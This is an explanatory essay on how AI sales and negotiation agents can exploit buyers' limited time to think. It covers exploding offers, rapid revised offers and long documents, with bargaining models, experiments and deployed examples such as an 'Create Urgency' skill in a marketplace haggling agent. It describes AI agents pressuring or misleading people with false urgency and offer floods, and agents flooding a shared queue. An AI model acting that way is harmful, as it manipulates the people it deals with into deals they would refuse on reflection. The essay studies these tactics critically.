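# How AI agents can exploit people's time to think in negotiations and sales

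## What does it mean to exploit someone's time to think?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps. Shops, car dealers and purchasing departments now use such agents to sell, buy and bargain, often with people. A person needs time to read an offer, compare it with others and perhaps ask for advice, while the agent needs almost none. Exploiting someone's time to think means using that difference to get them to accept a deal they would otherwise have refused. Human salespeople have long done this, and most of the research is about them because few experiments have directly tested AI agents that hurry people.

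Suppose a woman shopping for a used car opens a chat on a dealer's website. The dealer's agent offers her one for $30,000, on a five-year loan at 6.9%, and tells her the price expires in five minutes. She asks about the warranty. Four seconds later, the agent answers and makes a new offer of $29,400, on a six-year loan at 7.9%. While she is reading that, the agent sends another version with a service plan added, and then a link to the loan agreement.

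If she borrows the full amount, the $29,400 offer would cost her roughly $1,450 more over the life of the loan. It looks like an improvement because the price is $600 lower and her monthly payment would drop from about $593 to about $514. She could find the extra cost with a loan calculator in ten quiet minutes, but she has less than four and more offers are arriving.

The dealer here is the agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for, and the buyer is its counterparty. The buyer's deliberation time is the time she has to read, compare, take advice and decide before the offer lapses or she has to answer. The dealer has made a time-limited offer (or exploding offer), which lapses unless she accepts it by a stated time. If she could look at other cars and come back to the same price, it would be a free-recall offer. Her outside option is what she gets if there is no deal, perhaps a similar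 car across town. Negotiation researchers call the best outside option the BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Because she needs time to find out what her alternatives are, the deadline also keeps her from learning how good they are.

### Three tactics

In the example, the agent's five-minute limit shortens the time she has to decide, while its revised offers increase the number of decisions she faces per minute. The loan agreement and the service plan give her more to read. Once the agent sends more text, options or messages than she can examine in the time allowed, she faces an information flood.

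Some simple notation shows how these fit together. Let T be the time before she must answer, n the number of offers she has to consider, and m the average time it takes to examine one properly. She can examine everything only if

n × m ≤ T

A deadline reduces the time a person has to think, rapid revisions increase the number of offers she has to consider, and long documents increase the amount she has to read. If an AI agent sends her an offer every ten seconds for five minutes, she gets 30 offers and has ten seconds to consider each one.

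The inequality is crude, since people skim and thirty versions of one car deal have a lot in common. But it shows that an agent can pressure a buyer without announcing a deadline. If a new offer replaces the last one every ten seconds, the buyer has only ten seconds to consider each, even with no clock on the screen. A buyer on her lunch break already has a limited time T, so an agent can also pressure her with a contract too long to review before the break ends. A rule against countdown timers would not prevent either tactic.

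### Where hard bargaining ends

Some deadlines are real. A manufacturer's rebate may expire at the end of the month, or another customer may be on the way with a deposit. A dealer who mentions this is telling the buyer something she needs to know. False urgency means claiming a deadline or shortage that does not exist, as when a dealer says a price is good for only five minutes but still offers it after lunch.

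An agent can set a five-minute limit on a price for no outside reason and then enforce it. Its claim that the price will expire is true, but the limit is five minutes rather than two days only because the seller chose it. Whether a deadline is real therefore doesn't settle whether it is exploitative.

A seller can bargain hard without exploiting the buyer's time to think. Suppose the buyer's old car has broken down, she needs another by Monday, and the dealer's agent refuses to go below $30,000. The dealer is profiting from her lack of good alternatives. Even with a loan calculator, advice from a friend in the trade and every hour until Monday to think, she would still pay, because she would rather spend $30,000 than go without a car.

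As a working definition, a tactic exploits someone's time to think when it succeeds only because the person cannot examine the offer. The six-year loan meets this definition, assuming that the buyer signs because the lower payment looks like a saving. The Monday car does not meet it, and neither does a false five-minute timer on an offer the buyer would have accepted anyway. The timer is a lie, and consumer law may well forbid it, but the hurry did not produce the sale. Examining the offer has to include checking the deadline. Otherwise the definition would miss a false three-day limit, which gives the buyer plenty of time to check the numbers but no way to know whether the price will really expire.

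This definition is hard to apply to a single buyer, because nobody can see what that buyer would have done with another hour. But the effect of hurrying can be measured across many buyers, by randomly giving half of them five minutes to decide and the rest a day, then comparing how many accept. If 40 in 100 accept when hurried and 15 in 100 when not, about 25 of those 40 acceptances depended on the hurry. Some of those 25 buyers may not have been harmed, because people given a day sometimes dither and lose a deal that was good for them, but this measure is still much better than guessing at motives.

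The definition deliberately leaves out motives. A principal may tell an agent only to close as many deals as possible. If short deadlines help close deals, the agent may end up using them even though no one chose to hurry people.

### What changes when the seller is software

A human seller who spends an afternoon pressuring one customer has less time for others and, like the customer, eventually wants to go home. These limits are mostly weaker or absent for an AI agent.

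AI agents reply immediately and can keep replying. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents can work for longer than people and take in large bodies of text instantly, while existing institutions assume that human-speed oversight is enough. Alibaba's *Tmall Deepens Brand Investment and Rolls Out Agentic Capabilities for Merchants* describes a 2026 plan to give every merchant on its Tmall shopping site a team of AI agents that works around the clock.

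One system can also hold many conversations at once. Pactum, a company that makes software for negotiating with suppliers, advertises thousands of simultaneous negotiations in *Capture savings*, a page for its customers. It also offers a button that relaunches talks with suppliers who declined. A human buyer would need weeks of awkward phone calls to go back to everyone who refused. The same scale makes the randomised test above easy to run. A firm could use the test to find out whether its deadlines mislead people, or to find the deadline that sells best.

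AI agents can also tailor a sales pitch to each buyer. Consumer Reports' *How Car Dealerships Are Using AI to Upsell Service* describes "Pam", an AI voice that calls a car owner, asks for her by name and offers her discounts on servicing her 2024 Nissan Kicks. A good salesperson does this for regular customers, but software can do it for everyone in the database. Researchers are working on subtler versions. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3,014 bargaining tasks covering 9,892 products, which tests whether a seller's agent can keep track of what a buyer wants over a long negotiation. It is reasonable to want this skill in a seller's agent, but it could also be used to pick out buyers who are in a hurry.

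The last difference is that an agent loses almost nothing by waiting. In bargaining, the side that loses less by waiting can usually hold out for more, but an agent also has less reason than a human to rush anyone. Whether it pressures people or gives them time depends on how its principal sets it up, and deployed systems include examples of both.

### Agents facing people

*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, 2022) describes a chatbot that let suppliers answer at their own pace. In a pilot in Canada that began in January 2021, the chatbot, made by Pactum, negotiated payment terms and discounts with 89 suppliers. Negotiations took 11 days on average. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, and Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending involved. In interviews afterwards, 83% of the suppliers who had made a deal said the system was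 easy to use and that they liked being able to make a counteroffer and having time to think.

Those interviews left out the suppliers who had walked away, and one of the article's writers ran the project at Walmart. Some suppliers also complained that the script was wordy and would not let them return to earlier steps. These are mild forms of the reading load and lost offers described above. Still, the system can run 2,000 negotiations at once, and it closed deals without a five-minute time limit. Walmart has since expanded its use of the system, and Procurement Magazine (2026) describes the retailer as using Pactum at scale.

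The clearest documented use of time pressure comes from Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that haggles there for individual sellers, thousands of whom have tested it. At each turn, the agent works out what price the buyer has proposed, chooses an action such as a counteroffer or a refusal, and then picks one of seven "language skills" to shape the wording. One of these is "Create Urgency", which means reminding the buyer that the item may soon sell out or the price may soon rise.

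The system picks one of seven skills at random each turn. If all are equally likely, a five-turn conversation has a 54% chance of including at least one urgent message. The choice doesn't depend on whether other buyers are interested or whether the seller plans to raise the price. A single used item can always go to someone else, so "it may sell soon" is rarely outright false. "The price may rise" is harder to defend, since the seller sets the price.

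It is unclear how much the urgency achieves, because the results cover all the language skills together. When Kong and colleagues added these skills to a basic agent, the share of conversations that ended in a deal rose from 55% to 60%, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Prices also rose, from about 5% to about 10% of the way from the seller's lowest acceptable price to the asking price. (The paper describes a higher figure as better for the buyer, but by its own formula the seller gains.) Adding only the ability to read the buyer's price correctly raised the share of deals to 68%. Xianyu's agent therefore shows that a company has built time pressure into a bargaining agent, but not that the pressure gets buyers to accept deals they would refuse on reflection.

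Car dealers are a less clear case. In a 2026 survey cited in CarPro's *How AI Is Changing Car Dealerships*, 57% of dealers said they used AI in some capacity, which includes many uses besides haggling. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) retells a CBC News report about Zack Giacomelli, who tried to sell his 2021 BMW back to BMW Toronto. He texted with "Quinn", an AI agent he took for an employee. Quinn offered him $27,162.79 and wrote, "Let's lock in today at 3:30." An employee then called to say the offer was a mistake and the car was worth about $20,000. The dealership honoured Quinn's offer after CBC contacted it.

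The same-day appointment may have been a push to close the sale or just scheduling. Either way, it doesn't meet the definition, because the offer was too generous and Giacomelli would presumably still have taken it after a month's thought. After its agent made the offer, the dealership reconsidered and tried to back out. A customer who had agreed to a bad price at 3:30 might have found that much harder.

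There is even less information about other agents. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) lists Nibble, a bot that haggles over prices with customers of the clothing retailer ASOS, among the bargaining agents already used in real markets. Its description of Nibble doesn't mention deadlines or urgency.

### Agents on the buyer's side, and on both sides

A person can also have an agent advise them on an offer, or let it haggle and make only the final decision themselves. CarEdge, an American company, sells an agent that contacts several car dealers from a throwaway email address and phone number and negotiates the full price while the customer is at work. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* reports the company's unaudited figures of more than 137,000 negotiations and over a million messages to dealers. Buyers' agents can therefore flood people too,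 since a person at the dealership may have to read these messages, which average at least seven per negotiation.

General-purpose personal agents do similar work. Mason, a technology commentator, describes one, MoltBot, that spent three days haggling with dealers and saved its owner over $4,200. He also claims, without test results, that such an agent "doesn't fall for artificial urgency". Retailers are preparing for more of these customers. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (October 2026) announced agent profiles, a gateway and new terms of use for agents.

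When agents act for both sides, no person needs to read the offers as they arrive. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic gave 69 employees a $100 budget each and had its Claude model interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents then traded the employees' real belongings. A person in that position does most of their thinking before the bargaining starts, so a hurried interview could harm them as much as a hurried reply to an offer.

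Agents can also overwhelm shared systems without anyone asking them to. In one experiment in Anthropic's multiagent report, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A person reading that queue could not have kept up, although this was not a negotiation and the agents were not trying to confuse anyone.

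## Why can a deadline or a fast opponent worsen a deal?

The car buyer lost money because she mistook a lower monthly payment for a saving. But a rushed buyer can also lose money even if she reads every figure correctly and never panics. Economic theory gives two reasons. A deadline can keep her from seeing other offers, and an opponent who loses less by waiting can hold out for more. Economists developed both ideas with human buyers and sellers in mind, so applying them to AI agents is an inference, though not a large one.

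### Offers that lapse when the buyer leaves

Suppose the buyer needs a new car battery, and two shops sell the same one. The first quotes her a price p. The second shop's price is equally likely to be anything from $50 to $100, and going there costs her $2 in time and petrol. She will buy from one of them and wants to spend as little as possible on average.

With free recall, she can look at the second shop and still come back. She finds a lower price there with probability (p − 50)/50, and when she does, she saves (p − 50)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives her expected saving, so she stops looking only if

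(p − 50)²/100 ≤ 2

which means that p is at most about $64.

If the first offer lapses when she leaves, she would pay an average of $75 at the second shop, plus $2 for the trip. She therefore accepts any first offer up to $77. If the first price is $76, then with free recall she would go to the second shop and pay 76 − 6.76 + 2 = $71.24 on average. Under the time limit, she is right to accept the $76, but she pays $4.76 more than she would on average with free recall.

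| First price | Expected cost with free recall | Expected cost if the offer lapses | Cost of the time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 | $60.00 (buys at once) | $60.00 (buys at once) | $0 |
| $70 | $68.00 (looks first) | $70.00 (buys at once) | $2.00 |
| $76 | $71.24 (looks first) | $76.00 (buys at once) | $4.76 |
| $77 | $71.71 (looks first) | $77.00 (buys at once) | $5.29 |
| $90 | $76.00 (looks first) | $77.00 (leaves for good) | $1.00 |

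The first shop sells more with the time limit. If she can return to its $76 offer after checking the second shop, she buys from the first shop in only 48 cases out of 100. With the time limit she buys there every time, although the same battery was cheaper at the second shop in the other 52 cases.

In *Search Deterrence*, Armstrong and Zhou (2016) analyse how sellers discourage buyers from searching for other offers when products suit some buyers better than others. They find that, under fairly mild conditions, a seller gains by doing this. Buyers end up with products that suit them less well, and they often pay more.

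A strict deadline is not always the most profitable tactic. It wins some buyers who would have found something they preferred, but loses others who would have looked around and come back. In a numerical example from the working-paper version of Armstrong and Zhou (2013), these gains and losses cancel out exactly. The seller charges the same price and makes the same profit as it would if buyers could return later at that price, but buyers are about 6% worse off. The seller does better by letting buyers return at a price 43% higher. The share of its customers who buy without looking elsewhere then rises from 20% to about 70%, and its profit rises by 13%. A seller would presumably advertise this as a discount for buying today, although today's price is no lower than it would have been if buyers could return without paying more.

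A seller may not need to announce a deadline. A customer who comes back reveals that she found nothing better, which gives the seller a reason to raise the price. If she expects this, and returning takes any time or money, she won't return, so the first offer in effect expires when she leaves. This requires the seller to recognise her, which an AI agent can do if it keeps a record of every chat, unlike a supermarket. A written cap on the later price would give her a reason to return.

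Competition does not necessarily solve the problem. Armstrong and Zhou also model a market with two sellers and evenly spread tastes. When both sellers make exploding offers, prices rise and their combined profits fall. Each gains by hurrying its own visitors, but the higher prices drive some buyers away altogether. The damage is greatest when looking around is easy. In that case, few people would buy from the first seller without looking at the second if they could freely return to the first offer, but 40% do so when offers explode, even though they pay more.

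Searching for alternatives seems easy when shopping online. *Take it or leave it* (Sugden, Wang and Zizzo, 2019) points out that a time-limited offer deters search only if the buyer has little chance to check the alternatives before it lapses. Five minutes may be plenty of time to find another battery, but not another used car.

### The side that can afford to wait

The two sides can also haggle when there is no second shop. In the standard model, from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum. The player who receives a proposal either accepts it or refuses and makes a counteroffer. There is no limit on the number of rounds, but delay makes the deal worth less to both.

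A player's discount factor, written δ, measures how much a dollar received one round later is worth to that player now. Someone with a δ of 0.90 loses 10% of the deal's value with every round of delay, compared with 1% for someone with a δ of 0.99. The loss can come from impatience. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) describes another possible source, the risk that talks break down.

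Let x be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and y be player 2's share when player 2 proposes. If player 2 refuses an offer, the best she can expect is y one round later, which is worth δ₂y to her now. Player 1 therefore has to offer her only δ₂y. By the same reasoning, player 2 has to offer only δ₁x when it is her turn. This gives

1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

and solving for x gives the first proposer's share:

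x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on threats it would not carry out. In this outcome, the players agree in the first round.

If an AI agent with a δ of 0.99 makes the first offer to a person with a δ of 0.90, its share is 0.10/0.109, or about 92%. Two parties who both have a δ of 0.90 split the sum 53 to 47, with the larger share going to whoever proposes first. Suppose a dealer would take $29,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $31,000, leaving $2,000 to divide. An agent selling the car would get about $30,835, while a seller only as patient as the buyer would get about $30,053. The agent gets the higher price without waiting, because the buyer can foresee what she would lose by holding out.

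This suggests how the "Create Urgency" messages on Xianyu might work. A buyer who fears that someone else will take the item has more to lose by waiting, much as if her discount factor had fallen. If a message lowers her discount factor from 0.90 to 0.80 while the seller's stays at 0.90, her share of the deal falls from 47% to 29% when the seller makes the first offer.

Speed alone does not help the agent in this model. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that as the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the split depends only on how impatient each side is relative to the other. If the agent answers in a second rather than a day, the person also loses less by refusing an offer. With the figures above, the agent's share would fall from 92% to 91%.

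Speed matters more if every offer takes the person some effort, however quickly it arrives. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each side has a fixed cost per round, and there a first proposer with the lower cost gets everything. Suppose that reading and answering an offer takes effort worth $5 for the buyer and one cent for the agent. Whatever split they expect, the agent would give up at most a cent to avoid another round, so the buyer would lose at least $4.99 by refusing. The agent can therefore ask for $4.99 more, and the same argument applies to each new split until the agent has the whole $2,000.

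A real buyer would close the chat long before that, and being able to leave also protects her in the theory. In the models that Binmore and colleagues survey, an outside option helps her only if it is worth more to her than continuing to bargain, and then the other side has to match it. With the patient agent and the $2,000, an outside option has to be worth more than about $165 to help her. If she knows of another car that would leave her $600 better off, the agent has to leave her $600 better off too, but she needs time to find that car first.

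She could also doubt the deadline. Binmore and colleagues argue that a bargainer can dismiss a "final offer" as a bluff unless the other side would rather lose the deal than reopen it. Most sellers still want to sell an hour after the deadline. A firm could make the threat believable by programming its agent never to reopen an expired offer, although Pactum instead provides a button for relaunching failed talks.

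A fixed deadline on either side can matter more than patience. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) studies automated negotiators who keep their deadlines private, and finds that in most cases an agent's payoff doesn't depend on its discount factor, a measure of its patience. Being able to outwait the other side does help. A buyer whose lunch break ends at two o'clock is therefore in a weak position however patient she is, because the agent can keep negotiating after she has to leave.

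### What these models leave out

The battery buyer knows exactly how the second shop sets its price. Most people buying a car or a kitchen have only a rough idea, and a wrong guess can make a deadline much more expensive. Suppose the battery buyer thinks the second shop's price lies between $60 and $110, when it actually lies between $50 and $100. Under the time limit she would now accept anything up to $87, so she buys if the first shop asks $86. With free recall she would have checked the second shop and paid about $75 on average, so the limit costs her nearly $11.

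These models also leave out people's mistakes and their resentment of unfair treatment. Resentment can hurt sellers. In one experiment that Sugden and colleagues review, people tended to punish proposers who had set deadlines, even after accepting their offers.

Rubinstein's predictions look particularly unreliable here. Only relative impatience matters in his model, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 and a person with one of 0.99 should still split the money about 91 to 9, even though each round of delay reduces the value of the person's share by just 1%. Few people seem likely to accept that split. Fu and colleagues review laboratory tests in which people bargained with each other and often settled closer to an equal split than the theory predicts. In one test, changing the discount factors had only small and mixed effects. The 92% is better read as a sign that the more patient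 side gets more than as a forecast of how much.

### When thinking itself is costly

So far the buyer has done all her calculations instantly and for free. Suppose instead that checking a loan offer takes ten minutes, which she values at $5, and that one offer in a hundred hides an extra cost of $1,450. A check then saves her $14.50 on average, so it is worth doing. But if she expects a new version to replace the offer before she finishes, the check is worth nothing and she is right not to start. She then has to walk away or sign an offer she hasn't checked.

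*Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) models bargaining between two software agents with limited time to compute. Each agent represents a delivery company, and the companies could save money by pooling their routes. Finding good routes is hard, and each agent has a fixed number of computing steps before a deadline. It can use each step to work on a plan for its own company, for the other company or for both together. At the deadline, one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other refuses, each company uses its own plan.

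A step spent on the joint plan improves the possible deal, but that step isn't used to improve the agent's own plan, which is what it falls back on if there is no deal. A step spent on the other company's plan helps the agent estimate the least the other side would accept. How an agent divides its limited thinking time is therefore part of the bargaining.

In that model both agents get the same number of steps, but a person facing an AI agent has far fewer than the agent does. Say the car buyer has ten minutes, and each minute she spends calling other dealers improves her best alternative by $40. If nobody interrupts her, her alternative ends up worth $400. If she spends six of those minutes reading the agent's revised offers, her alternative is worth only $160, and a final offer worth $161 to her is enough to get her to sign. Meanwhile, the agent has time to improve its own position and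 estimate hers. It can gain this advantage even if every offer it sends is honest and clearly written.

Confusing terms can have a similar effect. Armstrong and Zhou describe a model by Ellison and Wolitzky (2012) in which searching gets more tiresome the more a buyer has already searched, so a seller whose prices are hard to understand wears her out before she reaches its competitors. If search becomes easier for some other reason, sellers in the model make their terms more confusing, and prices end up unchanged.

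Buyers may also need time to find out what they want. Larson and Sandholm, in *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*, start from the observation that bidders often don't know their own preferences and have to work them out. A buyer may need an evening to decide whether she wants a car with a large boot, and clearer terms from the seller wouldn't shorten that.

The time she takes to reply can also reveal information about her. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) found that, in bargaining experiments with people, buyers took longer to reject an offer when they were giving up more by rejecting it. A seller could therefore use a slow "no" to estimate how much a buyer is willing to pay. An AI agent can easily time every reply, while she can learn very little from its four-second answers.

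Limited attention is sometimes an advantage, however. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models a bargainer who loses track of how close the deadline is. Such a person may rationally refuse a last-minute ultimatum in the hope of a better offer, and the other side then concedes to save the deal. This works only if the other side is worried about losing the deal, and an AI agent with a thousand other chats open may not be.

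### When a deadline helps both sides

At the battery shop, the right to come back to a price of $76 is worth $4.76 to the buyer, and she might reasonably give it up for a large enough discount. If the first shop offers her $71 for an immediate decision, she pays slightly less than the $71.24 she would expect to spend if she were free to return to the $76 price. If the battery cost the shop $50, the shop makes a certain $21 instead of having a 48% chance of making $26. The buyer and the first shop both gain, largely at the second shop's expense.

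With the time limit in place, though, the shop could charge her $77 and she would still buy. She benefits only if something makes the shop lower its price in return for the deadline, and the shop may call its price a discount without having lowered it. In Armstrong and Zhou's market with two sellers, even the "buy now" price is higher than the price would be if both sellers let buyers come back later at no extra charge.

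A deadline that both sides know about can also limit the time they waste refusing offers, although they may still not agree until just before it. Binmore and colleagues find that some equilibria involve such refusals and costly delay when both sides pay the same small cost for each round.

Deadlines can also help people who put things off. Sugden and colleagues mention this as one possible purpose of supermarket promotions and department-store sales, which are open to everyone for days or weeks. A buyer who has meant to replace her tyres since spring may be glad of a sale that ends on Sunday. She still has time to compare prices, which she would not have if an agent gave her five minutes to decide.

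Sellers sometimes do better by giving people longer to decide. *Deadlines, Offer Timing, and the Search for Alternatives* describes how a person holding an offer with a long deadline becomes choosier about the alternatives, because she already has something to fall back on. That can make her more likely to take the original offer in the end. The effect is strong when both sides have perfect information, but weak when she can return to alternatives she has already seen. In that case, the paper recommends an exploding offer, which expires quickly. For example, if other dealers are holding their prices open for a buyer, a dealer following this advice would give her very little time to decide.

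## Does high-pressure selling work?

Hurrying a customer can win a sale, but the experiments suggest it is less reliable than its popularity implies. Some buyers accept an expiring offer too readily, others refuse one they should have taken, and some accept it and then retaliate against the seller. The sellers were people or simple programs that drew prices at random. None was an AI agent, and buyers may respond differently to a deadline set by one.

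### What salespeople do

Sugden and colleagues give three examples of high-pressure selling: a doorstep seller who says he is in the area today and won't be back, a telephone seller whose special price ends with the call, and a used-car seller who says another very keen buyer will return shortly. They cite Cialdini and Bone, who report that people who infiltrated sales businesses found that firms routinely instruct their staff to use such lines.

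*Exploding Offers and Buy-Now Discounts* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2011) describes a photography studio that makes customers choose their pictures the same day because it destroys the negatives. It also describes a life insurer whose quote expires after ten days, which is less time than it takes to get a quote from another insurer. The customer has plenty of time to read the policy calmly but can't compare it with another before the quote expires.

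Some of the pressure comes from the setting. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) notes that buyers may feel pressed simply because they can't walk away. The Australian state's rules on doorstep selling covered the timing and length of visits, and also applied to sales at the seller's own premises if the buyer depended on the seller for transport home. A chat window is much easier to leave than a showroom an hour out of town, but an AI agent can call again the next day at little expense.

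Salespeople also use small commitments and favours. A customer who has signed a form saying she would buy at the right price may feel awkward about backing out when the dealer claims to have found that price. One who has eaten a free lunch at an investment seminar may feel she owes the host something. Consumer Affairs Victoria groups free seminars with doorstep and telephone selling. The deadline experiments don't test whether these tactics work, although one of them shows that people return unkindness too.

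### Four seconds or twelve

A time limit could help a seller by flustering buyers into a bad decision or by stopping them from seeing what else is on offer. Sugden and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects.

In one experiment, 209 people, mostly students, each played thirty rounds of a shopping game. In each round, players had ten points to buy a good and kept whatever they didn't spend, at a rate of £1 for every 2.5 points. The computer turned over six cards one at a time, each showing a price. Five were blue, with prices from 0 to 10, and players could go back to any of them. The other card was red, with a price from 0 to 4, and was always one of the first three. In half the rounds, a countdown clock gave players either 4 or 12 seconds to accept the red offer before it vanished and the next card turned over.

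Suppose she has already seen blue prices of 2.27 and 4.09 when a time-limited offer of 1.75 appears. If she refuses it, three more cards will turn over, and she can then buy at the lowest blue price. The chance that all three cards show more than some price x is (1 − x/10)³, so the price she should expect to pay is

∫ (1 − x/10)³ dx from 0 to 2.27 = 2.5 × (1 − 0.773⁴) ≈ 1.61

Refusing is therefore slightly better on average, by 0.14 points. But 56% of the time none of the three cards beats 1.75, and she ends up paying more than the offer she turned down. A player who dislikes risk might sensibly take the 1.75.

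After the shopping rounds, the same people chose between sure amounts and lotteries, with no time limit. Each lottery had the same odds as one of the player's own rounds, though nobody told the players this. The researchers then estimated how often people would accept a time-limited offer that was as good, on average, as refusing it. Someone who didn't care about risk would be indifferent, so an acceptance rate above 50% suggests caution.

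| Time to decide | Accepted, first experiment | Accepted, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | not tested | 32% |
| 4 seconds | 55% | 52% |
| 8 seconds | not tested | 55% |
| 12 seconds | 69% | 70% |
| 18 seconds | not tested | 61% |
| Matched lottery, no limit (sure amount chosen) | 58% | 59% |

If panic made people buy, the 4-second offers should have sold better than the 12-second ones, and they sold worse. The researchers were surprised enough to run the second experiment, with 136 new people. In the first one, refusing a 12-second offer also meant sitting through slower cards afterwards, so bored players might have accepted to get the round over with. The second experiment turned over all the later cards at the same speed, and the pattern held. (The 2-second figure is low largely because time ran out while people were still thinking, which the computer counted as a refusal.)

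The hurried players also seem to have known what they were doing. In only 1.7% of rounds, they bought at one price while a lower one was available, and this figure was the same at both speeds. Their decisions matched their later lottery choices about 70% of the time or more, roughly as consistent as people are when they answer the same lottery question twice. Half of the players saw the remaining cards after accepting and half didn't. This made no significant difference, so wanting to avoid finding out what they had missed doesn't explain why people accepted.

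Both time limits forced people to decide before they could see the other prices. In a University of East Anglia news article, Sugden concludes that this is the main reason time-limited offers benefit firms. The researchers guess that the 12-second limit led to more sales because the price on the screen is certain while the others have to be imagined, so a longer wait gives people more time to worry about losing the certain price.

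The gain to the seller looks modest, though. In the same round, a red price of 1.61 would make accepting and refusing equally good on average. If that offer stayed open, it would be the lowest price at the end 59% of the time. People accepted equally balanced offers 55% of the time when they had 4 seconds to decide and 69% when they had 12. On this rough comparison with leaving the offer open, the seller loses a few sales in a hundred with the shorter limit and gains about ten with the longer one.

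The extra eight seconds gave players time to think but no new information, because the next card appeared only after the deadline. A car buyer who gets two days instead of five minutes can also phone other dealers, so this result doesn't show that dealers should give buyers more time.

Each offer was also just a single price, so players couldn't make mistakes like the car buyer's over the six-year loan. They also had thirty rounds of practice. In an earlier search experiment by Ibanez, Czermak and Sutter, which Sugden and colleagues cite, people with little time to decide did stop searching sooner, but the effect wore off as they gained experience. Few people buy cars often enough to get that kind of practice. I expect panic to matter more in a real showroom than it did here, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

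### Buyers who refuse good offers

Results from other experiments conflict on whether time limits make people search too little or too much. Huck and Wallace, in work first published by Britain's Office of Fair Trading, had people shop at two computerised stores and pay for each visit. People searched more than was worthwhile when the first store's offer stayed open, and too little when they had to take it or leave it.

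The Decision Lab's *Price framing and customer decision making in e-commerce*, a summary of Office of Fair Trading research, describes the decisions people made under time limits as poor. However, people who saw "drip pricing", in which the seller adds small charges to an initial price, got the worst deals.

In this game, a shopper who came back to the first store got a new price, which could be lower than the one that had expired. Many people acted as if that couldn't happen. Sugden and colleagues warn that this misunderstanding may have made the time-limited offers look better than they were. Real customers may well make the same mistake, since a salesperson who says a price ends today has no reason to add that tomorrow's might be lower.

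In *Search deterrence in experimental consumer goods markets*, Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang (2018) had people play the sellers as well as the buyers, and in some sessions replaced the buyers with programs that searched optimally. Human buyers were three times as likely to wrongly reject a time-limited offer as to wrongly accept one.

Buyers didn't complain about fairness in the survey afterwards, which suggests that resentment doesn't explain why some of them rejected good offers. Those who rejected good offers also tended to score worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose questions have tempting wrong answers. According to Sugden and colleagues' account of the study, Brown and colleagues therefore think that some people's quick reaction to an expiring offer is to get away from it. The more risk-averse buyers made the opposite mistake and accepted offers they should have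 refused.

So the same deadline drives one customer away and pressures another into buying. A third experiment, by Tang, Bearden and Tsetlin, is consistent with this. The median response to deadlines was close to the best one, but individuals varied a great deal. A human salesperson has to guess how a buyer will react. An AI agent with a record of someone's past chats might guess better, and could then hurry only the people who tend to give in, though none of these experiments tested this.

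The sellers in Brown and colleagues' market also held back. *Exploding Offers with Experimental Consumer Goods* (2014), the working-paper version, reports that they used time-limited offers less than would have been profitable, even allowing for the buyers who refused too often. They were less reluctant when the buyer was a computer, and their survey answers suggest that they held back partly out of concern for the other person. An AI agent instructed only to maximise sales might not hold back in the same way.

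### Buyers who get even

A sale can also go wrong after the customer says yes. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Deadlines Don't Work* describes experiments by Lau, Bearden and Tsetlin in which one player was an employer and the other a job candidate. The job offer works like a salesperson's "today only" offer.

The employer chose between an exploding offer and an extended one, which the candidate could keep while waiting to see whether a better job turned up. Either offer, if accepted, was worth €80 to each side. The better job had a 50% chance of appearing and was worth €200 to the candidate. After accepting the employer's offer, she had to either raise or lower the employer's payoff by €40, at no cost to herself.

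Among 102 MBA students, those who accepted an exploding offer punished the employer 55% of the time, compared with 10% for those who accepted an extended offer. In a second study, with a more general group, the figures were 39% and 6%. Exploding offers were also a poor way to hire, since only 32% of the MBA students accepted one. That is understandable, because waiting was worth €100 on average.

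I estimate roughly from these numbers that an exploding offer would earn the employer about €24 on average, after rewards and punishments. An extended offer would earn about €56 if candidates took it whenever the better job failed to appear. Yet 39% of employers in the first study and 55% in the second made exploding offers. Those who would have accepted such an offer themselves were more likely to make one, apparently because they assumed that others felt the same way.

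The game lets players take revenge easily and at no cost, so it exaggerates the risk to a seller. A woman who feels hustled into buying a car can't take the dealer's money, but she can write a bad review, have the car serviced elsewhere or cancel the sale where the law allows it. A dealer who relies on her coming back every year has more to lose than a doorstep seller who is leaving town.

Zorc and Tsetlin, in *Delay Your Offer, Not Your Deadline*, suggest that people may tolerate a short deadline if it comes with a sensible reason, such as a project that has to start on time. That may be part of the reason sellers say that another buyer is interested or that it is their last day in the area. Either story lets the seller blame the deadline on someone or something else, and both are easy to make up.

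### Deadlines that aren't real

In *Commitment and cheap talk in search deterrence*, Pan and Zhao (2023) tested whether buyers dismiss empty deadlines as bluffs. They let sellers in a laboratory market make claims that didn't bind them. Sellers' false claims that their offers would expire significantly changed buyers' decisions about whether to look elsewhere. Pan and Zhao explain this with a model in which some buyers naively believe the claims.

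When sellers could also change the price later, they instead falsely promised a low price to anyone who came back, then raised it for the buyers who did. An AI agent could do the same. Because this tactic needs no deadline, a buyer who has learned to distrust countdown clocks would get no warning.

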